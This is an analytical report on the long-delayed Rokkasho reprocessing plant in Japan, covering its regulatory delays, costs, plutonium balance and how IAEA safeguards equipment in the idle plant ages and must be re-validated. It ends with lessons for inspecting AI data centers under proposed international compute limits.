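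The postponements have become less frequent and longer. The first 22 moved the target by about 21 years, an average of slightly less than a year each. The next five moved it by eight and a half years, an average of about 20 months each.

JNFL set every date in the table no more than about four years ahead, and in November 2007 it expected to open the plant in three months. Inspectors who relied on these dates would never have planned for a wait as long as the one they had.

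### From faulty equipment to new standards

Engineers could find the causes of the technical delays. They could reinforce a shearing machine or retrieve a brick from the melter, then run the equipment again to test the repair. Problems with the melter alone halted the tests for about three and a half years, according to Jiji Press.

JNFL asked for the official inspection in July 2013, after its last melter run. The new safety standards took effect less than five months later, on 18 December. If the melter had worked in 2008, JNFL might well have completed the plant before Fukushima. It would presumably still have had to meet the new standards, but with years of operating experience.

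Under the new standards, operators must better protect nuclear fuel facilities against earthquakes and tsunamis and, in some cases, tornadoes, volcanoes and forest fires. A reprocessing plant also needs defenses against terrorist attacks and accidents specific to its process. Solvent can leak from the separation equipment and catch fire. Stored liquid waste can boil away, or the hydrogen it gives off can explode. World Nuclear News reports that JNFL has been adding equipment for severe accidents, strengthening pipework against earthquakes, and improving protection against internal floods and fires.

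JNFL applied under the new standards on 7 January 2014, according to 美浜の会. The NRA first had to decide whether the basic design was acceptable, and it granted a permit for the design on 29 July 2020, six and a half years after the application.

JNFL also had maintenance problems during this stage. In 2017 it emerged that the company had missed inspections for 14 years and that rainwater had got into a building housing an emergency generator. Even an idle plant needs such generators to keep its liquid waste cool if the outside power fails. A plant with a sound design can still be unsafe if nobody checks the equipment. Also in 2017, JNFL gave up its target of September 2018.

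### The detailed design review

After receiving the permit, JNFL had to show that the actual buildings and equipment would meet the standards. It submitted its design and construction plans in two parts. The NRA approved the first on 21 December 2022, and JNFL applied for approval of the second five days later.

The governor of Aomori asked JNFL to analyze why the review was taking so long. JNFL blamed poor communication with the NRA and poor coordination between its own departments. It also admitted failing to recognize when it needed to change designs that regulators had approved earlier. This is a fairly serious admission, because Rokkasho was largely built to older standards and much of the review consists of deciding which old designs are still good enough.

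JNFL thought it now understood the problem. It expected the second review to take about a year and the inspections after that another four to seven months, so it would have finished between about April and July 2024, with two to five months to spare before the end of September. By September 2026 the second review had already lasted three years and eight months.

Full operation has been postponed partly because the review covers about 20,000 pieces of equipment and JNFL and the NRA have no similar case to follow, as they would for a power reactor. World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* cites the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum for both points. The explanation is credible, but the forum represents the industry, and JNFL already knew both facts in December 2022.

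### The ground beneath the buildings

The earthquake design caused much of the later delay. To find out whether a pipe or tank would survive an earthquake, engineers start with the shaking in firm rock. They use a model of the ground above the rock to calculate how the shaking changes before it reaches a building, then calculate how the building transmits it to the equipment inside.

JNFL told Aomori Prefecture that, because the site is large and has many buildings, it had divided the site into western, central and eastern zones and used an averaged ground model. Averaging saves work, but the ground under a particular building may be softer or harder than the average.

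The difference can matter because a layer of ground amplifies some frequencies more than others. In a simple model, the frequency it amplifies most equals the speed of sideways waves through the layer divided by four times its thickness. A 20-meter layer with a wave speed of 400 meters a second would respond most strongly at 5 cycles a second. At 300 meters a second, the figure falls to 3.75. A pipe that naturally vibrates at about 3.75 cycles a second could then shake much harder than engineers had calculated from the average. (The numbers are only an illustration and do not describe the ground at Rokkasho.)

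When the ground model changes, engineers also have to recalculate how the buildings would shake and then check walls, supports, pipes and tanks against the new results. IPFM cites the review of the ground model as a major reason for the slow progress that led to the 2024 postponement.

IPFM also reports that the NRA worried that the project was "schedule-driven". A company that promises a completion date before it knows what the regulator will require has a reason to submit its explanations too early and hope they are enough. When the NRA then asks for more work, the attempt to save time causes another delay. JNFL's own account fits this fairly well. Its president, Naohiro Masuda, told Jiji Press that "there was a gap" between what the company thought it had to explain and what the NRA wanted to know. JNFL had described much the same problem to the governor more than three years earlier.

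The NRA's requirements may also have been hard to predict, since it was reviewing a commercial reprocessing plant under these standards for the first time. It is hard to tell from the published record exactly how much each side is to blame. But JNFL chose the target dates and knew it had misunderstood the NRA, so it could have allowed more time for the review.

### The schedule in 2026

JNFL's August 2024 plan was to finish explaining its designs by November 2025, obtain approval by March 2026 and complete the plant within the following year. In May 2025 JNFL reported no delays affecting this plan. That year The Japan Times quoted a company official as saying JNFL was "now confident to a certain degree" that it would meet the deadline.

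The explanations then fell behind schedule. At the end of April 2026, JNFL still had 26 of about 700 items to explain. It thought it could make up about six months by working more efficiently and using reserve days. Aomori's governor, Soichiro Miyashita, said completion "will definitely be delayed", while Japan's chief cabinet secretary said the deadline had not changed.

JNFL finished its explanations on 8 June 2026, more than half a year late. It said it would need three to four months to prepare an amended application reflecting the NRA's comments. Four days later, Kansai Electric told Fukui Prefecture that no major issues remained in the review and that JNFL could still complete the plant by the end of March 2027.

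JNFL had reordered the remaining work to keep that date. It plans to inspect the melter and disconnect the plant's sea discharge pipe without waiting for emergency drills to finish. This is reasonable if the jobs do not depend on each other, and JNFL points out that the melter inspection can go ahead earlier because it will use simulated waste. But overlapping the jobs leaves less time to recover if one goes wrong.

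By July the government was less confident. On 3 July Takashi Kume, an official from its energy agency, told Governor Miyashita that JNFL might finish the plant late and that the state would take responsibility for managing progress. Miyashita asked for a new schedule that JNFL was more likely to meet.

The amended application was still unfinished on 7 September. JNFL told the NRA that it was preparing documents for each article of the technical standards, starting with the main ones that Japan had tightened, such as those on earthquakes, fires, flooding and severe accidents. In December 2022 it had promised to speed up the second review by sorting its equipment by the same articles. The NRA told JNFL to keep explaining and to be more specific about its inspections, including where it would use substitute methods and where it would do more inspections of the equipment itself.

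JNFL had apparently not announced a 28th postponement by early October 2026, and the NRA had apparently not approved the second part of the plans. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that JNFL will meet its deadline, because it has announced delays late before. In January 2009, it moved its February target two days before the month began. In 2024, it concluded on 23 August that it needed more time and told the governor on 29 August, about a month before the deadline.

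The amount of work left is a better guide to whether JNFL will meet its schedule. In 2022, JNFL estimated that inspections would take four to seven months after the NRA approved its plans. If they take four months, the NRA would have to approve the plans by the end of November 2026 to keep JNFL on schedule. If they take seven, that deadline has already passed. JNFL has begun some inspections early, which could shorten the process, but it also has to finish construction work, connect new equipment to old and hold the emergency drills. Another postponement therefore looks likely, even if the technical review is nearly over.

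### What completion would mean

JNFL treats completion of the plant and the start of reprocessing as separate events. It uses "completion" for when it receives official confirmation after the pre-use inspections, and "operation" for when it begins cutting up spent fuel. Kansai Electric repeated these definitions in August but told Fukui's assembly that JNFL was still discussing them with the NRA and others. If JNFL vitrifies real waste before completion, part of the plant will be running while the plant is still officially unfinished.

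JNFL's provisional operating plan of January 2026 shows how slowly it expects to increase production:

| Fiscal year, starting in April | Spent fuel, tonnes | Plutonium recovered, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027 | 70 | 0.6 |
| 2028 | 170 | 1.4 |
| 2029 | 90 | 0.7 |
| 2030 | 400 | 3.2 |

JNFL plans to reprocess the first 70 tonnes in the second half of fiscal 2027. It plans to reprocess less in 2029 to allow time to replace the melters. By March 2031, it would have reprocessed 730 tonnes, less than the plant is meant to handle in one year. Even on this schedule, the plant would not reach full operation before the plan ends.

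The neighboring MOX fuel factory would start later than the reprocessing plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that JNFL expects the factory's first fuel in fiscal 2030. Before then, the reprocessing plant would recover 2.7 tonnes of plutonium, or about 340 significant quantities. Inspectors would have to track that plutonium as well as the material left from the active test.

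### The cost

The latest cost estimates are from June 2025. The Nuclear Reprocessing and Decommissioning Facilitation Organization, which manages the program, estimated that construction would cost 3.7 trillion yen (about $25 billion). The total, including 40 years of operation and decommissioning, is 15.6 trillion yen ($104 billion).

IPFM's *Rokkasho costs rise again* lists the organization's reasons for the increase, including measures to meet the new standards, updated economic indicators and the cost of maintaining the plant until its later completion date. JNFL therefore has to pay for the delay as well as for the safety work that caused it.

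If the plant ran at full capacity for all 40 years, it would reprocess 32,000 tonnes of fuel at an average cost of about 490 million yen ($3.3 million) per tonne. At half that output, the cost per tonne could nearly double, because much of the cost is fixed.

Canceling the project would save mainly the cost of the decades of operation still ahead, not the full amount. Most of the construction money has presumably already been spent, and because the active test contaminated the plant, someone will have to pay to decommission it even if it never reopens.

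### Why the utilities and the prefecture keep pressing

Japan's utilities need somewhere to send their spent fuel. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the cooling pools at three nuclear power plants will be full within five years. One is Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest, where a reactor restarted in 2026. Its general manager warned that without firm plans for the fuel, "our power generation will stall sooner or later".

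The utilities also argue that reprocessing makes better use of uranium and reduces the volume and toxicity of the waste. They have backed this position by providing staff to JNFL. Their federation sent about 30 more in 2026 at the government's request, bringing the total to around 120, according to JAIF.

Rokkasho would relieve the shortage of spent fuel storage only slowly. Reprocessing 730 tonnes by March 2031 would free only about a quarter of the plant's nearly full pool. Kansai Electric is already preparing alternatives, with plans to ship some spent fuel to France from fiscal 2027 and open an interim storage site around 2030.

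Local governments have built plans around JNFL's dates. When the company announced the 2024 postponement, Miyashita said, "I wonder who can really trust it anymore". The mayor of Rokkasho asked JNFL to take all possible measures, including support for the regional economy. In Fukui, where seven reactors were operating, the governor wanted the national government to explain what it would do. The officials objected to JNFL's unreliability but did not ask it to abandon the plant. Miyashita's request in July 2026 was sensible because a later date that JNFL could meet would be more useful to the prefecture than an earlier one it would miss.

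### Whether Japan needs the plutonium

Takubo and von Hippel think Japan should cancel the plant. The utilities announced in 1997 that 16 to 18 reactors would use 7 to 11 tonnes of plutonium a year by 2010. From the first MOX shipments in 1999 to the end of 2021, Japan's reactors used an average of only 0.2 tonnes a year. At the end of 2021, Japan still held 45.8 tonnes of plutonium, most of it in France and the United Kingdom.

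In 2018 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission said that Japan's plutonium stock would not grow above its current level. Takubo and von Hippel argue that Japan has kept this promise only because Rokkasho has not opened. They think the remaining stock would be easier and cheaper to deal with if the plant never added to it, and they complain that the government has never adequately explained why it will not consider cancelling the plant.

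Recent official figures support part of their case. In early 2022 the utilities planned to use 2.1 tonnes of plutonium in fiscal 2026, but the plan they published in February 2026 has only 0.7 tonnes for that year, the same amount for fiscal 2027, and none for fiscal 2028. The stock is officially forecast to rise from 43.6 tonnes in March 2028 to 45.0 tonnes a year later, as JNFL starts separating plutonium again.

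That would still be below the 46.6 tonnes that Takubo and von Hippel give for 2018. JNFL's plan would add 3.9 tonnes over the following two years, so the utilities would have to use at least 2.3 tonnes in that time to stay below the 2018 level. The four reactors that can now burn MOX have a combined guideline of 2.1 tonnes a year, which would be enough if the utilities could get the fuel made and loaded.

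At full capacity, however, Rokkasho would separate more than three times as much plutonium each year as those four reactors are expected to use. The government requires JNFL's final operating plan to consider the balance between plutonium supply and demand. Unless more reactors begin using MOX, the government would have to hold the plant below full operation or let the stockpile grow, even if all the equipment works and has NRA approval.

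## How was the idle plant monitored, and what must be re-validated before it runs?

JNFL has not cut up any spent fuel at Rokkasho since October 2008, but the plant still holds thousands of tonnes of it, along with several tonnes of separated plutonium. Inspectors have monitored this material for 18 years with equipment meant for a running plant. Before the plant restarts, they will need to re-validate the equipment, which means showing by test or calibration that it still measures what it should.

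### What is still in the plant

Most of the plutonium is in spent fuel. The Nation's *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* gives a total of 2,968 tonnes of fuel at the site, of which 890 belong to Tokyo Electric Power.

*The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists 26,734 kg of plutonium in spent fuel at the country's two reprocessing plants, Rokkasho and Tokai, at the end of 2025. That is more than 3,300 significant quantities, but anyone who wanted to use it would first have to separate it. The two plants also held 3,781 kg of separated plutonium, or about 470 significant quantities. Most of this is probably at Rokkasho, which had 3,604 kg at the end of 2008.

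About 8 percent of Rokkasho's stock was still in process in 2008, and some solution may remain in the tanks. An earlier edition of JNFL's progress sheet, *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2025年９月29日時点）* (2025), lists the start of "solution and waste treatment" separately from the start of cutting fuel, which suggests that the tanks hold more than waste. The plant also had 229 cubic meters of high-level liquid waste in March 2026.

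Outsiders can no longer see Rokkasho's share of the separated plutonium. In *Reference Material*, an article on the website of the anti-nuclear group CNIC, Matsukubo objects that the government has combined the figures for the two plants since the end of 2022. He expects the data to become even more obscure once Rokkasho starts up.

Rokkasho and Tokai separated no plutonium in 2025, yet their operators found 3.2 kg less than their books showed. That is more than Rokkasho's shortfalls for 2007 and 2008 combined, although it was processing fuel in those years. The difference is less than 0.1 percent of the stock, so ordinary measurement error could explain it. It could also have come from Tokai, where decommissioning may be disturbing plutonium that had settled in the equipment. The 2025 figures combine the two plants, so they don't show which one had the shortfall. The IAEA found no sign of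 diversion anywhere in Japan that year, so its inspectors evidently did not regard the 3.2 kg as one.

The operators also moved small amounts between categories, transferring 1.0 kg to "retained waste" and 0.9 kg back to the main inventory. Retained waste is material that is still on site but cannot currently be recovered, such as plutonium in liquid waste. Inspectors therefore have to follow changes in the accounting records even when the plant is stopped.

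### Checks that continue and checks that lapse

In an idle plant, inspectors mostly have to show that nothing has moved. In the pool and the MOX store, they do this largely with cameras, seals and radiation detectors. If inspectors measured a canister in 2007 and have kept continuity of knowledge since, they only need to correct the result for radioactive decay.

Tank levels are easier to interpret than during the active test because the liquid should stay where it is, though they can still change when water evaporates or staff take samples. If a tank's level falls by 1 percent through evaporation, the plutonium concentration should rise by about 1 percent, because the plutonium stays behind. If solution leaked or someone removed it, the concentration should stay the same. Inspectors can tell the difference by taking a sample, but not from the level alone.

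They also continue to verify the inventory. The Cabinet Office attributes the small changes in the reprocessing plants' stock to sampling, inspections and similar work. Calculating the amount of material unaccounted for requires a physical inventory.

With no material moving through the plant, inspectors can no longer follow fuel assemblies into the shearing machine, measure new hulls, track neptunium through the process or compare what leaves one tank with what reaches the next. The detectors used for these checks normally have little to detect, so a fault can go unnoticed until the detector reports it or someone tests the detector with a radioactive source.

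JNFL's records give some idea of how much work an idle plant still creates. In early 2023, its staff met the IAEA and Japanese inspectors every day. JNFL checks about 150 seals and monitoring devices four times a year, and each round takes ten person-days. In 2024, it estimated that keeping its maintenance work from affecting safeguards equipment would take 672 person-days a year, or about three full-time jobs. These figures don't include the inspectors' time.

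### The lighting failure of January 2023

On 28 January 2023, from about 10 a.m. until noon, the IAEA could see nothing through its camera in one of the plant's two fuel feed cells. The cell, in the head-end building, contains the crane that feeds fuel assemblies to the shearing machine. The IAEA watches the cell even when the plant is idle because it is one of the routes by which fuel could leave the spent fuel pool.

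JNFL had installed the cell's 11 lamps for crane maintenance, and the IAEA's camera relied on the same light. Eight lamps ran on the ordinary power supply, and the other three ran on a second supply that a diesel generator could back up. That morning JNFL switched off the ordinary supply to inspect a distribution board. The electricians had confirmed that the second supply was on, but they did not know that all three of its lamps had burned out, one each in 2017, 2018 and 2021.

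JNFL had told the IAEA ten days earlier that some of the lights would go off, but nobody at the company noticed that all of them had gone off. When an operator looked into the cell at 1:30 p.m., the lights were back on. JNFL learned of the blackout only on 9 February, when an IAEA inspector who had reviewed the images emailed to ask about it.

Japan's own reviewers had missed the problem or failed to report it. The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), which regularly checks the camera images for the NRA, rechecked the data on 9 February and confirmed that the cell had been dark. According to NMCC's *日本原燃株式会社 再処理工場 前処理建屋 燃料供給セル A 系におけるセル内照明の全消灯の発見及び原子力規制委員会への報告に関する遅れについて（報告）* (2023), the IAEA suggested that the gap might affect its continuous monitoring of the pool and require re-verifying the spent fuel there.

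That would have been a lot of work to make up for three failed lamps. JNFL found from the crane's operating record that no fuel had moved during the two hours, and it said there was no fuel in the cell. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the company the camera is there to check. The inspectors' radiation detectors in the cell walls don't need light, so they may have helped make up for what the camera couldn't see. It is unclear whether the IAEA verified any of the fuel again.

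Two similar failures had already occurred at JNFL. In August 2014, lightning near the plant caused a brief drop in voltage that put out the lights in the feed cells, and nobody noticed for about 24 hours. The next month, JNFL turned the lights off for an electrical inspection without telling the inspectors, because the department responsible for safeguards had not read an internal notice.

The IAEA then asked for lighting that would stay on during a power cut. In a September 2015 test, inspectors found that one lamp on the cell's east wall gave the camera enough light. JNFL moved three of the east-wall lamps to the backup supply between December 2017 and January 2018. One of the three had burned out in October 2017 and was still out when JNFL finished the work.

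The manufacturer had stopped making the lamps, and JNFL had 13 spares for 106 lamps in cells around the plant, so its maintenance staff decided to save the spares. They could still see well enough to work on the crane, so they put off replacing the dead lamps until the crane was due for maintenance. As of November 2018, JNFL planned to replace the light fittings after it completed the plant. It kept postponing completion, which delayed the repair too, until it decided in June 2022 to start replacing the fittings in fiscal 2023.

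After the 2014 failures, operators had begun checking once a shift that the cell was not completely dark. This check would catch a total blackout but not the gradual loss of the backup lamps, because the other eight lamps were still on. Testing a backup requires checking each part of it or switching off the main supply while someone is watching.

JNFL replaced the three lamps by 23 February 2023. The NRA found the company's first report on the causes inadequate, asked for another in April, and accepted the second in March 2024. In that report JNFL acknowledged that its safeguards department had not told other departments which equipment the inspectors depended on or how to maintain it. This included the lighting, the power supply to the inspectors' instruments, the sampling system and the sensors behind the tank monitoring. JNFL's new internal rules, which took effect in December 2023, require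 at least one of the three backup lamps in the cell to be on. The company also planned to connect the lights in other monitored areas to a backup supply and to convert the cell lighting to LEDs by the end of fiscal 2027.

In a 2023 trial, JNFL began reviewing maintenance jobs for their effect on safeguards. It found that 37 of the 701 jobs could have affected the inspectors' work. Seventeen needed temporary lighting, 12 needed protection for the inspectors' instruments, and four needed another way to keep the power on. Staff also reported 23 burned-out lamps in monitored areas.

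JNFL considered the measures effective because no similar failure occurred during the trial. That is weak evidence, since the trial lasted less than a year, and more than eight years had passed between the second blackout of 2014 and the one in 2023. The number of affected jobs is more informative, because it means maintenance had probably been putting the monitoring at risk for years, usually without visible result.

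### How monitoring equipment ages

The failed lamps are a documented case of ageing at Rokkasho. The IAEA does not appear to have published a list of the instruments it has replaced there. For most other components, the likely problems can only be inferred from how similar equipment ages elsewhere.

**Detectors and electronics.** A neutron detector is usually a sealed tube of gas that can work for decades. The electronics that amplify its signal tend to fail sooner, for example when moisture gets into a connector. Inspectors will probably notice if a detector stops completely, but a small loss of sensitivity is harder to see. The instrument for MOX canisters counts neutrons in pairs, so a 3 percent loss of sensitivity lowers the pair count by about 6 percent and makes the canister appear to contain that much less plutonium.

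Inspectors can check a detector with a source of known strength, but the source also weakens with age. Californium-252, a common choice for testing neutron detectors, loses half its strength in about 2.6 years. A source from 2006 would have about half a percent of its original strength today.

The plutonium in the plant has also changed since 2008. More than half of the plutonium-241 has decayed into americium-241, which makes the surrounding oxide powder emit more neutrons. A detector beside a glove box that still holds some powder should therefore show a slowly rising count. If the count has stayed flat, the detector may have lost sensitivity.

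Replacing a detector part does not have to break continuity of knowledge. Inspectors can measure the same source before and after the change and adjust the calibration. If the detector monitors a route out of a storage area, they also need a second instrument or a person to watch the route while the detector is off.

Radiation damages the cameras' image sensors and darkens their lenses, and their batteries and storage wear out. A gradual loss of quality is visible in the images if someone looks at them. The safest way to replace a camera is to have the old and new ones record together for a while. If that isn't possible, a seal or another camera has to cover the gap, or inspectors may have to verify the material again.

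**Computers and software.** A computer bought for the active test would now be 20 years old. Its manufacturer has probably stopped supplying parts, and the operating system may no longer get security updates. Keeping the machine off outside networks reduces the security risk, but it doesn't help when a disk fails and no modern computer can run the old program. Johnson and Ehinger recommended modular equipment with spare parts on site, so that inspectors could replace a faulty part themselves. They also recommended that instruments send enough state-of-health data for technicians in Vienna to guide the repair.

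Inspectors can run the data from the active test through both the old and new software and compare the results. If the new program calculates a different volume or misses an alarm, they can find out why before they depend on it.

**Encryption keys.** The devices that store encryption keys can wear out. Some are designed to erase the key if someone opens the case, and a dead battery may also erase it. An encryption method that was adequate in 2006 may now be too weak. Inspectors would notice a lost key when their software could no longer authenticate the data. A new key would authenticate later data, but it couldn't prove that data recorded between the loss and the replacement were genuine. Inspectors also have to keep the means of checking data signed with the old key, or they could lose confidence in the archive.

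Cable insulation hardens and connectors corrode over time. Inspectors can locate a fault in an optical fiber by sending a pulse of light down it and timing the reflections. They may still need to look at the spot, because a legitimate repair and an attempt to intercept the signal could produce similar readings.

Seals are more likely to be damaged by accident than to wear out. In August 2020, JNFL staff were putting protective covers over seals in the MOX building when they found that IAEA and NRA seals on a cable box were already damaged. They concluded that workers taking down scaffolding had probably hit the seals with a pipe. Before inspectors can replace a damaged seal, they have to establish that nobody tampered with what was behind it.

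**Pressure lines in tanks.** The air that bubbles through a tank's measuring tubes can dry out the solution at their tips and leave crystals. A partly blocked tube raises the pressure and makes the tank seem fuller than it is, while a leaking tube has the opposite effect. Comparing tubes in the same tank and monitoring the air flow can reveal either problem. The gauge is fairly easy to replace because it is outside the cell, but the tube is inside. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* uses the term "signal splitting" for giving inspectors a copy of the signal from JNFL's sensor. With this arrangement, a fault in the sensor affects both JNFL's and the inspectors' readings.

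**Staff.** Operators who were 45 when JNFL last cut up fuel are now 63. Written procedures preserve some of what they knew, but often not the reasons. In January 2019, for example, after two of the feed cell's backup lamps had burned out, JNFL gave a different department responsibility for the lamps. The old department had never set a rule for replacing them, and the new one thought they mattered only for its own maintenance.

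JNFL has since assigned three more people to its safeguards department, including some with maintenance experience who can train the others. It also gave safeguards training to 3,528 employees and contractors in 2023. All of them answered every test question correctly, which suggests the test was easy. A drill with a simulated fault would better show how people would respond to a real one.

### Checking the plant again

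The IAEA does not appear to have published a plan for re-validating the equipment at Rokkasho. The order below is an engineering inference, based on each step depending on the ones before it. For example, changing the pipes after a tank has been calibrated may invalidate the calibration.

| Step | Documented so far | Announced by JNFL | Inferred next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the design | Inspectors checked and scanned cells before the active test | Connecting new equipment to old | Check the connections and scan the cells again where possible |
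| Recalibrate tanks | Inspectors took part in the original calibrations | None known | Add measured amounts of liquid from outside the cells |
| Test instruments | Inspectors calibrated detectors during the active test | Treating solutions and waste; cutting 70 tonnes of fuel | Use test sources first, then real material |
| Re-authenticate data | The IAEA added authentication to shared systems | None known | Renew keys and test each signal from end to end |
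| Rehearse declarations | JNFL simulated taking an inventory | None known | Practice with old data and deliberate errors |

JNFL's safety work has made the first step larger. In its earthquake review alone, the company has to explain the design of 1,717 pieces of equipment, 14,058 sections of pipe and 135 valves. In September 2025 it was also revising its protection against tornadoes, fires and severe accidents. Most of these items probably haven't changed in ways that matter to inspectors. A stronger pipe support, for instance, doesn't give anyone a new way to remove plutonium. But an emergency water line to a tank is also a new connection to that tank, so inspectors need to know where it goes.

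Since December 2023, JNFL has required any department that plans to add, alter or remove equipment to tell the safeguards department during the design stage if the change might affect the information that inspectors hold. The safeguards department can then send updated design information to the NRA.

Inspectors can check new connections most easily while they are still exposed. Scheduling these checks could be difficult because JNFL is doing some of the installation work late in the project and is already short of time. Inside the contaminated cells, inspectors would also need an adapted laser scanner, which was not yet available when Johnson and Ehinger wrote in 2010.

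The tanks come next. Engineers can't repeat the calibration as freely as before the active test, because any liquid they add now may become contaminated and need treatment. If a tank still contains solution, they can calibrate only the part above it until they empty the tank. It would make sense to begin with the 12 vessels that have the inspectors' most accurate gauges.

### A tank that reads half a percent low

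Suppose engineers recalibrate a tank by adding 1,000 liters of water through an external line. The inspectors use the old equation to convert the pressure into a volume and get 995 liters. This 0.5 percent error is ten times the uncertainty of the best gauges during commissioning.

One explanation is that the calibration has drifted. Another is that 5 liters never reached the tank. A pipe 25 meters long with an internal diameter of 16 millimeters holds about that much, and if it was empty at the start and did not drain, the missing water would still be inside it. Engineers can distinguish the two by adding the water in steps and recording the result each time:

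| Water added, liters | Result if the calibration has drifted by 0.5% | Result if the line retained 5 liters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 95 |
| 500 | 497.5 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 995 | 995 |

Drift makes the gap grow as the tank fills, while water left in the line makes it 5 liters from the first step onward. A single measurement of the full tank would give 995 liters in both cases.

If the gap grows, engineers should still look for other causes before they change the equation. They could connect a second gauge to the same tube to see whether the first one is wrong. They should also check the temperature, because an uncorrected difference could look like drift. Water at 37°C is about half a percent less dense than at 20°C, so it produces about half a percent less pressure at the same depth.

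If the water was in the line and engineers changed the equation anyway, they would introduce a 0.5 percent error into a tank that had been working properly. If this was the input accountability tank, the error would affect every batch. JNFL plans to recover about 2 tonnes of plutonium by March 2029, and 0.5 percent of that is 10 kg, more than one significant quantity. At full capacity, the same error would come to about 33 kg a year.

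If the drift is real, inspectors also need to know when it began. If it began after 2008, it would have had little effect on the accounts, because the plant was not processing fuel. But if the tank already read half a percent low during the active test, the accounts for that period could be wrong by about 18 kg. The new calibration can't show when the drift began, but inspectors could check old transfers between neighboring tanks, or years of readings from a tank whose contents did not change. If those readings stayed steady after allowing for evaporation, the drift probably began before them.

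### From test sources to real fuel

Once the tanks are calibrated, inspectors can test the radiation detectors. A sealed source shows whether a detector responds and whether its signal reaches the inspectors' computer. It is less useful for checking how well an instrument measures a box of MOX powder or a basket of hulls, because the size, shape and composition of the material affect the result. To check the canister instrument, inspectors could remeasure a few canisters of the MOX already in the store and compare the results with those from the active test, after correcting for decay.

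JNFL plans to treat solutions and waste. If it does this before new fuel arrives, inspectors could run another test by following a limited amount of real material between tanks. They would have to wait for spent fuel to test the shearing machine and the hull counters. The 70 tonnes that JNFL plans to reprocess first would take only about 15 days at the plant's maximum pace. That should be enough to find major faults, but it won't provide many material balances for estimating normal measurement errors.

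Inspectors will also have to confirm that the data they receive come from the right instruments. They could apply a known pressure to a gauge and check that the same value appears on their own computer. They could also disconnect a cable or open a sealed cabinet to see whether the system raises an alarm. Any instrument or computer replaced since the active test needs these checks even if it appears to work normally, because the original authentication covered the old equipment.

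Finally, JNFL and the inspectors need to practice their routine. JNFL could declare the contents of the idle tanks at an agreed cut-off time, and inspectors could check how long the declaration takes to arrive and whether their software can read it. They could then repeat the exercise with data from 2007 or 2008 and include a few deliberate errors, such as a transfer whose figures don't add up, without telling the reviewers.

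Such a rehearsal would test the staff and the software, but nobody can test JNFL's estimates of the plutonium in the columns and evaporators until the plant starts cutting fuel again.

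## What does this imply for AI data centers monitored from before they open?

Several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree on limits to AI development and let inspectors verify compliance inside data centers. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips. These chips are expensive and few companies can make them, so inspectors could track them much as the IAEA tracks plutonium. If inspectors install their equipment before a data center opens, they will face some of the problems the IAEA had at Rokkasho.

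### What the proposals would put in a data center

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it can be done safely. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers were using for near-leading models in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility.

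*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for checking rules like these. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use equipment outside them: network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

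Inspectors would use the layers for what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, which means checking that declared, permitted work accounts for all the large-scale computing that took place. This resembles a material balance, and Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the IAEA uses.

Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might develop and deploy devices outside the chips with several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take several years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually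 Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic, but the design is still schematic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) does rate physical inspection by human inspectors as ready to use now, though it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

None of these proposals appears to discuss Rokkasho. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools for use with AI but does not appear to cover the plant or commissioning. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories, none of which is about commissioning or re-validation. Any lesson from Rokkasho for data centers is therefore an inference, and it has to allow for some large differences between a reprocessing plant and a data center.

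### What makes a data center different

If a camera fails at Rokkasho, inspectors can measure the plutonium again. Computation leaves no such material, so if a network tap at a data center fails for a day, nobody can measure that day's computation afterwards. Inspectors could rerun a declared workload to see whether they get the same result, but this wouldn't reveal other work on the same chips.

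Inspectors can at least count the chips, as they count fuel assemblies in the pool. Krawec suggests that data centers could submit hardware inventories modeled on the IAEA's lists of nuclear material. She rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because it needs an international body with the power to demand the inventories.

The accounts would also have measurement errors. If inspectors could estimate the total computing at a 100,000-chip site to within 1 percent, the error could be as large as the output of 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days. As with plutonium at Rokkasho, a small percentage of a large total can be enough for a serious violation.

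An AI company's code, training data and models are also much more sensitive than JNFL's plutonium figures. Harack and colleagues warn that measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second may let someone extract data from it, though combined readings would not pose the same danger. They propose that the site produce "cryptographic commitments", short codes that can later prove what data the site handled without revealing the data now. The owner could then take the data to a neutral data center, where software would check them against the rules without showing them to the inspectors.

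Rokkasho has also been under construction for decades, whereas a company can open a data center in phases a few months apart and replace the chips within years. A data center can do prohibited work long before it is complete. By Scher and colleagues' figures, its first 25,000 chips could perform more than 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours.

### Inspect before access closes

Inspectors had to examine Rokkasho's cells before radiation made them inaccessible, but nothing comparable keeps people out of a data center. Inspectors can ask the owner to switch off a rack and open it, even years after the data center opens.

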